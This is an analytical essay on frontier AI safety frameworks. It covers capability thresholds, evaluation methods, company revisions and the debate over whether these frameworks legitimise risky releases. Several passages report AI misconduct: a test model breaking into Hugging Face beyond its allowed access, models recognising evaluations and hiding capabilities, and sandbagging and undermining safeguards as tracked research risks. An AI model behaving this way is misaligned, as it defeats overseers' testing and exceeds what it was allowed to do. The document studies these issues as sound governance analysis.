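# Do published frontier AI safety thresholds legitimise the release of risky systems?

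## How a published threshold leads to a release decision

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which capabilities of its most advanced models it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. For example, a company might promise that if tests show a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it will add certain protections before releasing the model or hold it back. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Critics hold that these documents turn a dangerous release into an approved one, because the company that wants to release the model also sets the limit and judges its own compliance. Defenders credit them with making companies test models, delay releases and explain their decisions when little else did.

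### Where the frameworks came from

The idea of publishing safety thresholds came in 2023 from METR, then called ARC Evals, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first policy setting such thresholds that September, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such a policy, and four more joined later. In August 2024, METR compared the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies.

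METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published policies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that the number more than doubled that year, and Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) still counted twelve. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed that six of the other signatories had no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, while IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind. Companies also revise their policies, so what a company has promised depends on the date. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine numbered versions.

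Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, identify two purposes for a company's safety framework: to describe how the company manages risk, and to justify the claim that its practices keep risk at an acceptable level. The second is much harder because, as METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its survey, there is no consensus on what an acceptable level would be.

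### One model, from threat to release

Halden, an invented developer, has a new model called Larch. Its staff begin with a threat scenario, an account of how somebody could use the model to do severe harm. In theirs, a biology graduate with no specialist laboratory training uses Larch to produce a known pathogen. Choosing the scenario is already a judgement, and it is easy to overlook because a danger that nobody at Halden writes down never reaches the later steps. Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research are the most common scenarios in the published frameworks, and only some include persuasion. Stelling and colleagues assessed the twelve documents against 65 criteria, and most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified.

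Halden then needs a capability threshold, a described level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. Its staff choose both the level and the wording, writing that Larch crosses the threshold if it gives "significant" help to a person like the graduate. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), real companies have set these levels ad hoc and with limited justification. A capability threshold differs from a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm that a decision-maker will accept, such as a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people. Halden has no risk threshold. Real frameworks have a similar gap, as all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate.

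To test Larch, Halden recruits forty graduates and gives half of them the model and the other half an ordinary internet connection. The Larch group completes an average of eleven of twenty laboratory planning steps, and the other group completes eight. The difference is the uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using the model. Halden decides whether three more steps are "significant". Before the trial, it also decided how hard to try to draw out the model's abilities, and a weak attempt yields a low, reassuring score. Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey contain a commitment to draw out the model's full capabilities.

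Suppose Halden concludes that Larch has crossed the threshold. The conditional promise takes effect, and the company adds safeguards, which are measures to lower the model's risk. It trains Larch to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers to detect misuse, restricts access to some functions, and protects the weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Halden again chooses the measures, and outsiders may have had little information about them beforehand. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to "developing" mitigations rather than specifying them in advance.

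Every safeguard leaves some risk, which engineers call residual risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which draws on the practice of safety-critical industries, assigns the decision about it to a "risk owner", who either accepts the remaining risk or spends more to reduce it. Halden is its own risk owner. Its staff may write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that Larch is safe enough for a stated use, but the argument only has to persuade Halden's own managers. The published standards leave them plenty of discretion. OpenAI's second framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a model with High capability. Under the first version's more mechanical rule, OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or lower after mitigation, though OpenAI did the scoring.

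If the safeguards fall short, Halden is supposed to stop. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. These conditions are often qualified by phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and Stelling and colleagues could not tell from most of the documents who held the final decision or a veto. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that frameworks were fuller than before but sometimes still lacked clear decision authority. Halden's chief executive approves Larch and also decides whether to sell it to everyone or offer it only to a few vetted customers.

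Halden finally publishes a system card, the document that accompanies a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. (Anthropic also issues a periodic Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk of its models and explains why the company proceeds.) Halden decides what to include and what to withhold as commercially or militarily sensitive. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes justifying a deployment as both documenting and validating the reasons for going ahead. A company can do the documenting alone, but validation is much less valuable when it comes from the people who made the decision.

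A threshold-and-disclosure scheme lets a developer release a model above a danger level once the developer has added safeguards and disclosed the risk. If the scheme is purely voluntary, nobody outside Halden has to agree to any step.

Several of the steps also depend on the baseline Halden uses to measure Larch's danger. Suppose the malicious graduate has a 0.5% chance of success with a search engine, 1.7% with a rival company's model already on sale, and 2% with Larch before safeguards. (Real risk also depends on how many people try and how many die if they succeed, but the chance per attempt is enough for this example.) Larch's absolute risk, the total risk it poses whatever other models exist, is based on the 2%. Its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools, is based on the gap of 0.3 percentage points between Larch and the rival's model.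 If the rival's model were not on the market, the comparison would be with the search engine and the gap would be 1.5 points, although Larch would be the same. If Halden's safeguards stop nine attempts in ten, the residual chance of success with Larch is 0.2%. A reader of the system card needs to know which of these figures Halden compared with its limit, if it had one.

### Three meanings of "legitimise"

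As early as 2023, a commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right*, a defence of responsible scaling policies, worried that the policies "bake in (and legitimise)" the assumption that there will be a substantial period in which models trigger the tests but are still safe. People who make this complaint can mean three separate things.

To "legitimise" a release can mean to justify it morally. In this sense, a framework legitimises the release of Larch if it helps make the release defensible to the people who bear the risk. Good thresholds and working safeguards could contribute to that, but publication alone could not, because telling strangers about a risk is not the same as getting their consent.

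Public acceptance is easier to win. Customers, journalists and legislators see that a company has a framework and assume the company is careful. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls these frameworks "a mainstream signal" of responsible risk management, but adds that their real-world effectiveness remains largely untested.

Publishing a safety framework fulfils one legal duty but creates another, which is to follow it. In the European Union, a company whose models pose systemic risk can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires a framework. A company that declines to sign must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means (METR, 2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating it, though Stelling and colleagues note that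 the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. Laws that require developers to publish and report on risk, but set no limit on the risk itself, are called disclosure-based regulation.

Halden could have any of these without the others. If its safeguards work and the benefits of Larch warrant the remaining risk, the release may be morally sound even though the public distrusts the company and its lawyers have missed a filing date. Halden could win over the press with a well-designed document while its classifiers fail. It could also comply fully with a law that requires only publication, having set its threshold so high that no model will reach it. Evidence of acceptance or compliance is therefore not evidence that a release was justified, and a critic who shows that a release was unjustified has not shown that the framework caused anyone to accept it.

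### The argument of October 2023

Both sides set out their positions within weeks of Anthropic's first policy. Evan Hubinger published his defence on 14 October 2023, and Simeon Campos published his attack eleven days later.

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) compares responsible scaling policies (RSPs) with ISO 31000, a general international risk management standard. Campos had been working on AI standards with risk managers from other industries. Under ISO 31000, an organisation first decides how much risk it may take, then looks for risks, estimates them, and treats them until they fall below that limit. Campos's main complaint was that the RSPs skipped the first step. They named capabilities, which he regarded as symptoms, and gave no probability of harm. When Anthropic called an outcome "unlikely", a reader could not tell whether it meant one in ten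 or one in a thousand, and so could never show that the company was wrong. He also found no systematic process for finding risks beyond those listed.

His remaining objection was to the "white knight clause", his name for an exception that lets a company that considers itself responsible go ahead with a dangerous system because less careful rivals would otherwise get there first. He argued that every developer considers itself responsible, so every developer could use the exception, and that a company has no standing to decide that society should bear a greater catastrophic risk. He acknowledged that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened form of the clause. To estimate the danger, he relied on forecasters and researchers he knew, several of whom put the yearly chance of extinction from an ASL-3 system well above 1%. ASL-3 was the most demanding tier that Anthropic had fully defined at the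 time. This poll of acquaintances has no stated method and is weak evidence, but his complaint about missing probabilities does not depend on it.

Hubinger worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP), as he disclosed at the top of *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). The post answered campaigners who wanted a halt to AI development. He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should write that condition into an RSP. He thought companies would agree to such terms more readily than to an immediate stop, because the strictest terms would bind only future models. He did not claim that the policies of 2023 were enough. He thought developers knew how to test what a model could do but not yet what it would try to do, and he wanted the policies to state explicitly where tests for the second would be added later. Governments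 would then make the voluntary rules binding, which he thought they do readily when most of an industry has signed up and a few firms have not.

Another defence, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, also denied that voluntary policies could replace regulation, but argued that even preliminary ones create urgency about protective measures and make a pause more likely. The two camps therefore agreed on more than their titles suggest. An unsigned reply under Campos's post identified the real disagreement as whether adopting weak rules now makes stronger rules easier or harder to get later. Campos expected legislators to think the weak version was enough, because it appeared to involve no trade-off between safety and progress, and expected dangerous models to arrive before anyone could correct the mistake. The reply predicted repeated chances to legislate as AI grew in economic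 importance.

### What would count as evidence

Campos described a test of his argument in which an independent body would choose a panel of forecasters, risk managers and AI experts. The panel would estimate the yearly chance that particular states steal an ASL-3 system, the chance that somebody then uses it for a biological weapon, and the chance of a catastrophe before the next level's tests give a warning. High estimates for a model that a framework had cleared would support his argument, while low estimates from a panel without conflicts of interest would badly weaken it.

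Evidence would support Hubinger's side if it showed a company delaying or withholding a model at real cost because of a test result, commitments tightening as models improve, or governments turning those commitments into binding conditions. It must also give some reason to think the company would have acted differently without the framework. If Halden would have installed a safeguard anyway, to keep its customers or avoid a lawsuit, that safeguard isn't evidence that the policy had any effect.

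The record so far supports Campos on whether commitments tighten. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75% of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model did the first pass of the coding and no second person coded independently, and some weakenings may be sensible corrections of early mistakes. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the hope that companies would start with modest commitments and strengthen them over time. At the start of 2025, a reader who returned to Hubinger's post concluded that voluntary RSPs were not "pauses done right", but that RSPs imposed through international regulation might be. Hubinger replied that government action had been part of his plan from the start.

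Governments have since legislated, at least in the EU and California, and both sides can cite the laws in their favour. Legislators built on the voluntary documents, as Hubinger predicted. Campos worried that they would copy the form of those documents without adding a limit on risk. Whether that happened depends on what the statutes require of a company whose model has crossed a threshold the company set itself.

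## What the thresholds count as dangerous

AI developers and legislators have based thresholds on four measures: the computing power used to train a model, the model's abilities, the size of the harm it might cause, and the probability of that harm. A dangerous model can fall below a threshold based on any of these.

### Four kinds of threshold

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Developers know this number before training starts, and it needs no interpretation. But it is a crude guide to danger, because a small model trained on virology papers may be more useful to a terrorist than a large one trained on novels. It is also becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes advances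 in reasoning that unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Compute is more useful for deciding when to test a model. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the 2024 version called for a full reassessment whenever a model's "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements.

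A capability threshold, like the one the hypothetical developer Halden set for its model Larch, measures danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but it covers only the abilities that somebody thought to describe. It also leaves out how the model tends to use those abilities and how many people will have access to the model. Larch might fall just short of the threshold for one graduate and still be dangerous with a million users, because a few of them would succeed by luck.

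An outcome threshold sets how much harm counts as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's obligations in California and the EU, uses a lower threshold. The harms it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion. An outcome threshold defines what staff are trying to prevent, but they cannot use it alone to decide on a release, because the harm would occur afterwards. A limit per incident can also miss harm spread across many small incidents. For example, a hundred thousand frauds of $20,000 each would cost $2 billion in total, but each would be far below the $1 billion limit.

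OpenAI's two figures differ by a factor of at least twenty in deaths, but the stricter figure does not come with stricter capability thresholds. The upper two tiers for biological and cyber risk in the governance document repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. Either these thresholds were already low enough to prevent much smaller disasters, or the outcome figure has little influence on where OpenAI sets them.

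A risk threshold combines severity with probability, so it is the most direct of the four. It is also the hardest to apply. Halden's staff would have to estimate how many people will try to misuse Larch, how many will get past the safeguards, and how many of those will manage the laboratory work. If they guess too low at any step, a dangerous model could end up within the limit.

Capability thresholds became the usual kind mainly because a developer can test for an ability before release without estimating how many terrorists there are. OpenAI explicitly limits thresholds to capability areas for which it can build or adopt an evaluation that closely tracks the potential harm. This is sensible for the harms it can measure, but it means that a danger may have no threshold because nobody knows how to test for it.

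Most frameworks still lack the limit on risk that Campos asked for in 2023, so an outsider can ask whether a model crossed a capability threshold but cannot check whether the threshold is in the right place.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently looked beyond specific abilities. Anthropic now heads its list "capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could cross that threshold without becoming more capable if its developer gave it more access. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that all developers share thresholds on general capability, based on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) alongside other evaluations, but it gives no figure. A general threshold might catch dangers that nobody had listed, though it would also delay a capable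 but harmless model.

### The wording, company by company

OpenAI's current thresholds date from April 2025, and the company has said it plans to replace them. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI thinks the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds two weeks later, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Anthropic's wording below comes from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind's comes from the third version of its framework (September 2025) and xAI's from its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025).

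| Developer | Biological risk, lower line | Biological risk, upper line | Cyber risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without a human | High: automates attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without a human, or plans and runs novel attacks from a high-level goal |
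| Anthropic | Non-novel: significantly helps people with a basic technical background create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Novel: replaces the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need for a new weapon | No line |
| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | No separate line | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
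| xAI | Answers 1 in 20 or more restricted queries | No separate line | No graded levels of ability |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower biological thresholds look similar, but a model could cross one without crossing the other. Suppose a model can guide a graduate through growing a known pathogen but can't help with spreading it. It crosses OpenAI's threshold, which covers help to "create" a threat, but on a literal reading it doesn't cross Anthropic's, which covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. Anthropic's staff might well decide that growing the pathogen was the hard part and treat the threshold as crossed, but the wording leaves that to their judgement.

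A model's measured effect also depends on the comparison year. In Halden's trial, graduates with Larch completed eleven planning steps and graduates with today's internet completed eight. If graduates with only the tools of 2021 would have completed five, Larch adds six steps against OpenAI's 2021 baseline and three against today's internet. Fixing the year prevents each new model from raising the baseline and making the next one look harmless. Anthropic names no comparison year for its lower threshold, although a footnote to its upper threshold gives the best models of 2023 as an example.

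The gap has larger consequences at the higher thresholds. If a later version of Larch could help an expert design a pathogen as bad as the worst known ones, but could not help formulate or disperse it, the model would cross OpenAI's Critical threshold. OpenAI's framework would then require the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold covers the whole path from design to dissemination, so the same model could fall short of it. Even if the model crossed that threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats.

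The four companies could reach four different answers about the cyber risk of one model. Suppose Larch can break into reasonably well-defended company networks by itself but fails against banks and power grids. OpenAI would rate it High and require safeguards against misuse before an outside release. Anthropic's table has rows for non-novel weapons, novel weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyberattacks, so its policy would trigger nothing specific. (Anthropic says that its Usage Policy and other work deal with concerns this policy doesn't cover.) Google DeepMind's staff would have to judge whether the break-ins would amount to harm on a severe scale. Larch would meet xAI's numerical criterion if it refused enough of the requests in the test, however well it could hack.

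xAI's condition for release is that the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries, meaning requests the company wants it to refuse. Unlike the other criteria, this measures how the model behaves with its safeguards on. A model with expert knowledge of virology can pass if it refuses reliably, while a weak model that answers everything fails even if its answers would not be dangerous. The limit is also looser than it sounds. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried twenty times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one phrasing will often refuse the next, but attackers also learn from each refusal. The score also depends heavily on which queries are in the test. A set full of crude requests would produce a low score without showing much about how the model would respond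 to a skilled attacker.

xAI uses MASK to assess the risk that humans lose control of a model. MASK tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise indicates it believes. The company requires a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2, so a model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass. Even a low dishonesty rate would be only partly reassuring, because MASK does not measure whether a model could sabotage its own developer's work. Still, anyone who can run the tests can check whether xAI has met its numbers, which is not true of thresholds that rely on words like "significantly" or "meaningful". But the numbers come without an argument that a model just inside them is safe enough to release.

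### Below the lowest line, and off the list

The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to add safeguards for a tracked danger once a model reaches High. OpenAI's governance document gives unusually concrete examples of what can fall below that point. The lowest tier for cyber risk includes models that may give material technical help to active operations, as long as the attack methods are already known. OpenAI's examples include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that prolongs a campaign. In the lowest tier for biological and chemical risk, a model may give experts a minor advantage, troubleshoot common failures without being asked, and provide step-by-step procedures with specific parameters.

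So a model can be of real use to a criminal and still need no extra safeguards under the framework. It may have some anyway, because OpenAI says its wider safety measures also cover many harms below the "severe" level. But those measures are ordinary company practice, and the framework sets no test they have to pass before release.

Other harms have no threshold at all. OpenAI sets thresholds for a harm only if it meets five criteria: a plausible path to the harm, a way to measure the relevant ability, a severe result, a risk that is "net new" compared with the tools of about 2021, and damage that is either immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta has a related requirement that its model "uniquely" enable the harm. A harm that builds up over years can fail OpenAI's last criterion however large it becomes. For example, if a model slowly made a country's voters unable to agree on who had won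 an election, the severe harm would not happen on any single day, and someone could always argue that a remedy was available.

Persuasion is the clearest example of a danger that no longer has a threshold. OpenAI's first framework had a Critical threshold for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their interests. The April 2025 version has no threshold for persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it would handle these risks through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by watching for violations after release. The governance document lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, since OpenAI needs to cover it there, but it contains no tiers for it. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing before it. This view has some merit, because you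 can learn little from a single persuasive message about a campaign that depends on thousands of fake accounts. But it doesn't explain why a company couldn't do both, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework five months after OpenAI removed its persuasion threshold.

OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", dangers it is studying but has not given High and Critical thresholds. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on it, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and the company cannot fully study the danger alone. The others concern the model's own conduct: working for long periods without direction, deliberately underperforming in tests, copying itself and acquiring resources, and undermining its safeguards. OpenAI does attach responses to some of these. For instance, it must write a report on its safeguards against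 misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend), but only if the model is already High or Critical in a tracked area.

### Corrections and relaxations

Companies usually say they change a threshold to make it fit the danger better. That can be true even when the new threshold is easier to stay under, so the stated reason does not show whether the change weakened protection. It is more useful to check whether any model would have crossed the old threshold but does not cross the new one, and if so, whether anything else now covers that model.

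Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research several times. In March 2025 the company split it into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Crossing the lower level required Anthropic to write a case identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how it had dealt with them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on judgements more subjective than the company liked.

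Two weeks later Anthropic published a complete rewrite of the policy, in which the test was whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The current version has no entry-level threshold. A model that did everything a junior researcher does, but left the overall pace of progress unchanged, would have crossed the lower 2025 threshold but would not cross today's. Anthropic relaxed the trigger just as it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had met the old one.

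Anthropic still has to examine its models for misalignment under the new policy, and now has to start earlier. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The new policy also has a separate entry for misaligned AI systems, which applies as soon as they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. But three stronger measures are required only at the higher research threshold: ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of AI development and a guaranteed outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports. Anthropic concedes in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding requirements, may be sensible, but it has not yet added any.

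In April 2026 Anthropic clarified what it meant by "doubling the rate of progress". The phrase could mean that researchers became twice as productive or that AI capabilities improved twice as fast, and Anthropic said it had meant the second. This is the harder condition to meet, because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic said on its update page that the change did not significantly affect the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to bring the definition closer to the original intent.

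The July 2026 revision also excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. In Anthropic's illustration of a normal year, computing power and better algorithms each contribute a threefold improvement, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, a factor of about 81. Now suppose that other sources of progress weaken, so that the yearly factor would drop to three without AI assistance, but AI tools hold it at nine. The tools have doubled the rate compared with a world without them, since nine is three times three, but the revised definition does not count this. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might stay steady.

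Anthropic's threshold is coherent as an account of runaway improvement, and the policy acknowledges that it has been hard to define. But it leaves out the case where a company already depends on AI for much of its research. The entry for misaligned systems may cover some of the resulting danger, but the stronger measures would not apply unless the models could also replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, which is the other way to cross the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for the speed of progress is still lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement requires either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A threefold acceleration could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold without being fast enough to meet OpenAI's. However, OpenAI has kept a lower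 threshold, High, which a model reaches if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

The consequences of crossing a threshold changed along with the definitions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. In the current version, the firm commitments to delay development apply when Anthropic has a significant lead, or when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong argument for their own safety.

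Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, explaining only that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025, its upper weapons threshold covered models that could substantially improve a moderately resourced state programme. The current threshold covers models that a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, could use in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The resulting weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

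Parts of this change are an improvement. Whether a model replaces a rare specialist is easier to argue about than whether it "substantially" improves a programme, and a private team is a less capable adversary than a state. But it is harder for a model to replace specialists than to help them. A model that halved a state programme's development time, while the programme still needed its own specialists, could have crossed the March 2025 threshold but would probably not cross the present one. In that respect the change looks like a relaxation as well as a clarification, and one short phrase is little justification for it. Anthropic explained its July change to the research threshold at much greater length.

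Companies also sometimes tighten their thresholds. After one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI acknowledged that its new monitoring had not been running on that model because staff had underestimated the model's capabilities. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires this monitoring, which uses about 20% extra computing, for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. This requirement is effectively a new capability threshold, and OpenAI set it lower than it otherwise would have because of the incident.

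### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published the most detailed attempt to grade these documents. They adapted their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave some more weight than others. They scored every company on every criterion, and for each of the 780 scores they gave the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

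A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, triple the median, without having to invent anything. That is more telling than the low scores themselves, which are unsurprising when the standards come from much older industries. The gap was widest in governance, where the best available practices would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Most frameworks named no executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds, even the best practices would earn only 39%, the lowest of the four areas. Safeguards against loss of control were also very weak, with most companies describing research they hoped to do.

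The grading has limits, some of which the graders acknowledge. They scored what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do, and they checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The scoring also involved judgement. The team is from SaferAI and includes Campos, and the criteria adapt a framework that he and others published in 2025. A low score therefore shows that a document is far from that framework, which will matter less to a reader who thinks AI needs a different one. For that reader, the quotations are more useful than the percentages because anyone can check them. The highest score, 34%, went to a policy that Anthropic replaced two months later.

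## How a developer decides that a threshold has been crossed

A capability threshold has no effect until somebody at the company decides that a model has crossed it. Staff run several kinds of test, none of them decisive, and each measures something easier to observe than the danger itself. Senior people then judge from the combined results whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### From test scores to a judgement

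The easiest evidence to gather comes from automated benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer marks. Halden could run one on Larch overnight. A low score is informative, because a model that can't answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to teach anyone to grow a virus. A high score is harder to interpret, because answering a well-posed exam question is easier than helping a confused beginner work out why her cells have died. Once models score close to full marks, a benchmark also can't distinguish a much more capable model from its predecessor. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that report on the personal blog ai.rud.is, says this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability.

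In an expert trial, often called red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model and judge whether that help would work. They can follow up a promising answer, which a fixed benchmark cannot do. But specialists ask precise questions and notice mistakes, so they may get more out of a model than a novice would.

Uplift studies, which are controlled studies with people, come closest to testing what most biological thresholds describe. Halden's trial with forty graduates was an uplift study, but it covered only planning on paper. Studies in which people do the laboratory work are slow and expensive, and until 2026 the published ones were very small or very short.

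The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds recommends combining several kinds of evidence, and testing separately whether a model helps with each obstacle a terrorist would face, such as obtaining materials, fixing a failed protocol or releasing the weapon. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough, and it leaves each developer to decide how much help counts as "significant". Two companies could therefore follow the guidance, get identical results and reach opposite conclusions.

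### Crossed, not crossed, or impossible to rule out

If a company concludes that a model has not crossed a threshold, its framework requires no new safeguards for that danger. Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which it has since replaced, required a model to be "sufficiently far away" from the threshold before Anthropic could release it under the existing ASL-2 protections, so a model just short of the threshold was not supposed to qualify.

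In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons but not with novel ones. It does so because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the novel-weapons threshold. Comparing a model with its predecessor is quick and often sensible, but if Anthropic misjudged Mythos 5.1, it has probably misjudged Opus 5.5 in the same way.

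If a company concludes that a model has crossed a threshold, it can usually still release it. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic then had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and carry out a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need the stronger safeguards tied to the next threshold.

Finally, a company may be unable to rule out a crossing, as OpenAI said of Astra in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. Before it had finished testing, it tightened security around the model, extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation, and arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test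 the model. It paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

Weak tests lead to more protection if a company adds safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, and to less if it treats the threshold as not crossed until tests show otherwise. Two companies with the same threshold and the same test results can therefore treat a model very differently.

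### What a clean test can show

Suppose Halden's staff ask Larch twenty times for a complete, workable plan for growing the pathogen, and experts find a fatal error in every plan. This result could still be luck, because a model that succeeded one time in ten would fail twenty times in a row about 12% of the time.

Statisticians handle this by asking how high the true success rate could be before such a clean result became implausible. If Larch succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

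upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The bound is about 14% for twenty attempts. Sixty clean attempts would lower it to about 5%, and Halden would need 299 to get it below 1%. A 14% success rate is not negligible because a user can try again, as they can under xAI's limit of 1 in 20.

Real tests usually establish less than this, because the formula assumes twenty independent attempts. If Halden's staff wrote five prompts and ran each of them four times, the four runs of a prompt would tend to fail for the same reason. In the worst case, where repeated runs add no information, Halden has only five independent attempts and the upper bound is 45%.

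The bound also applies only to the conditions of the test. If Halden's staff used clumsy prompts, gave Larch no access to scientific databases, or stopped as soon as the results looked reassuring, a patient attacker might get Larch to succeed more often than it did in the test. Developers call the effort to bring out a model's full ability "elicitation", and no statistical correction can make up for too little of it.

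More attempts do not help if the model recognises that it is being tested and holds back, because they only measure more precisely how it behaves under test. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its case on misalignment, saying that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes and may have stronger hidden capabilities.

A written test can also exaggerate the danger, because somebody still has to do the laboratory work to turn a workable plan into a working pathogen.

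### The trial with 153 novices

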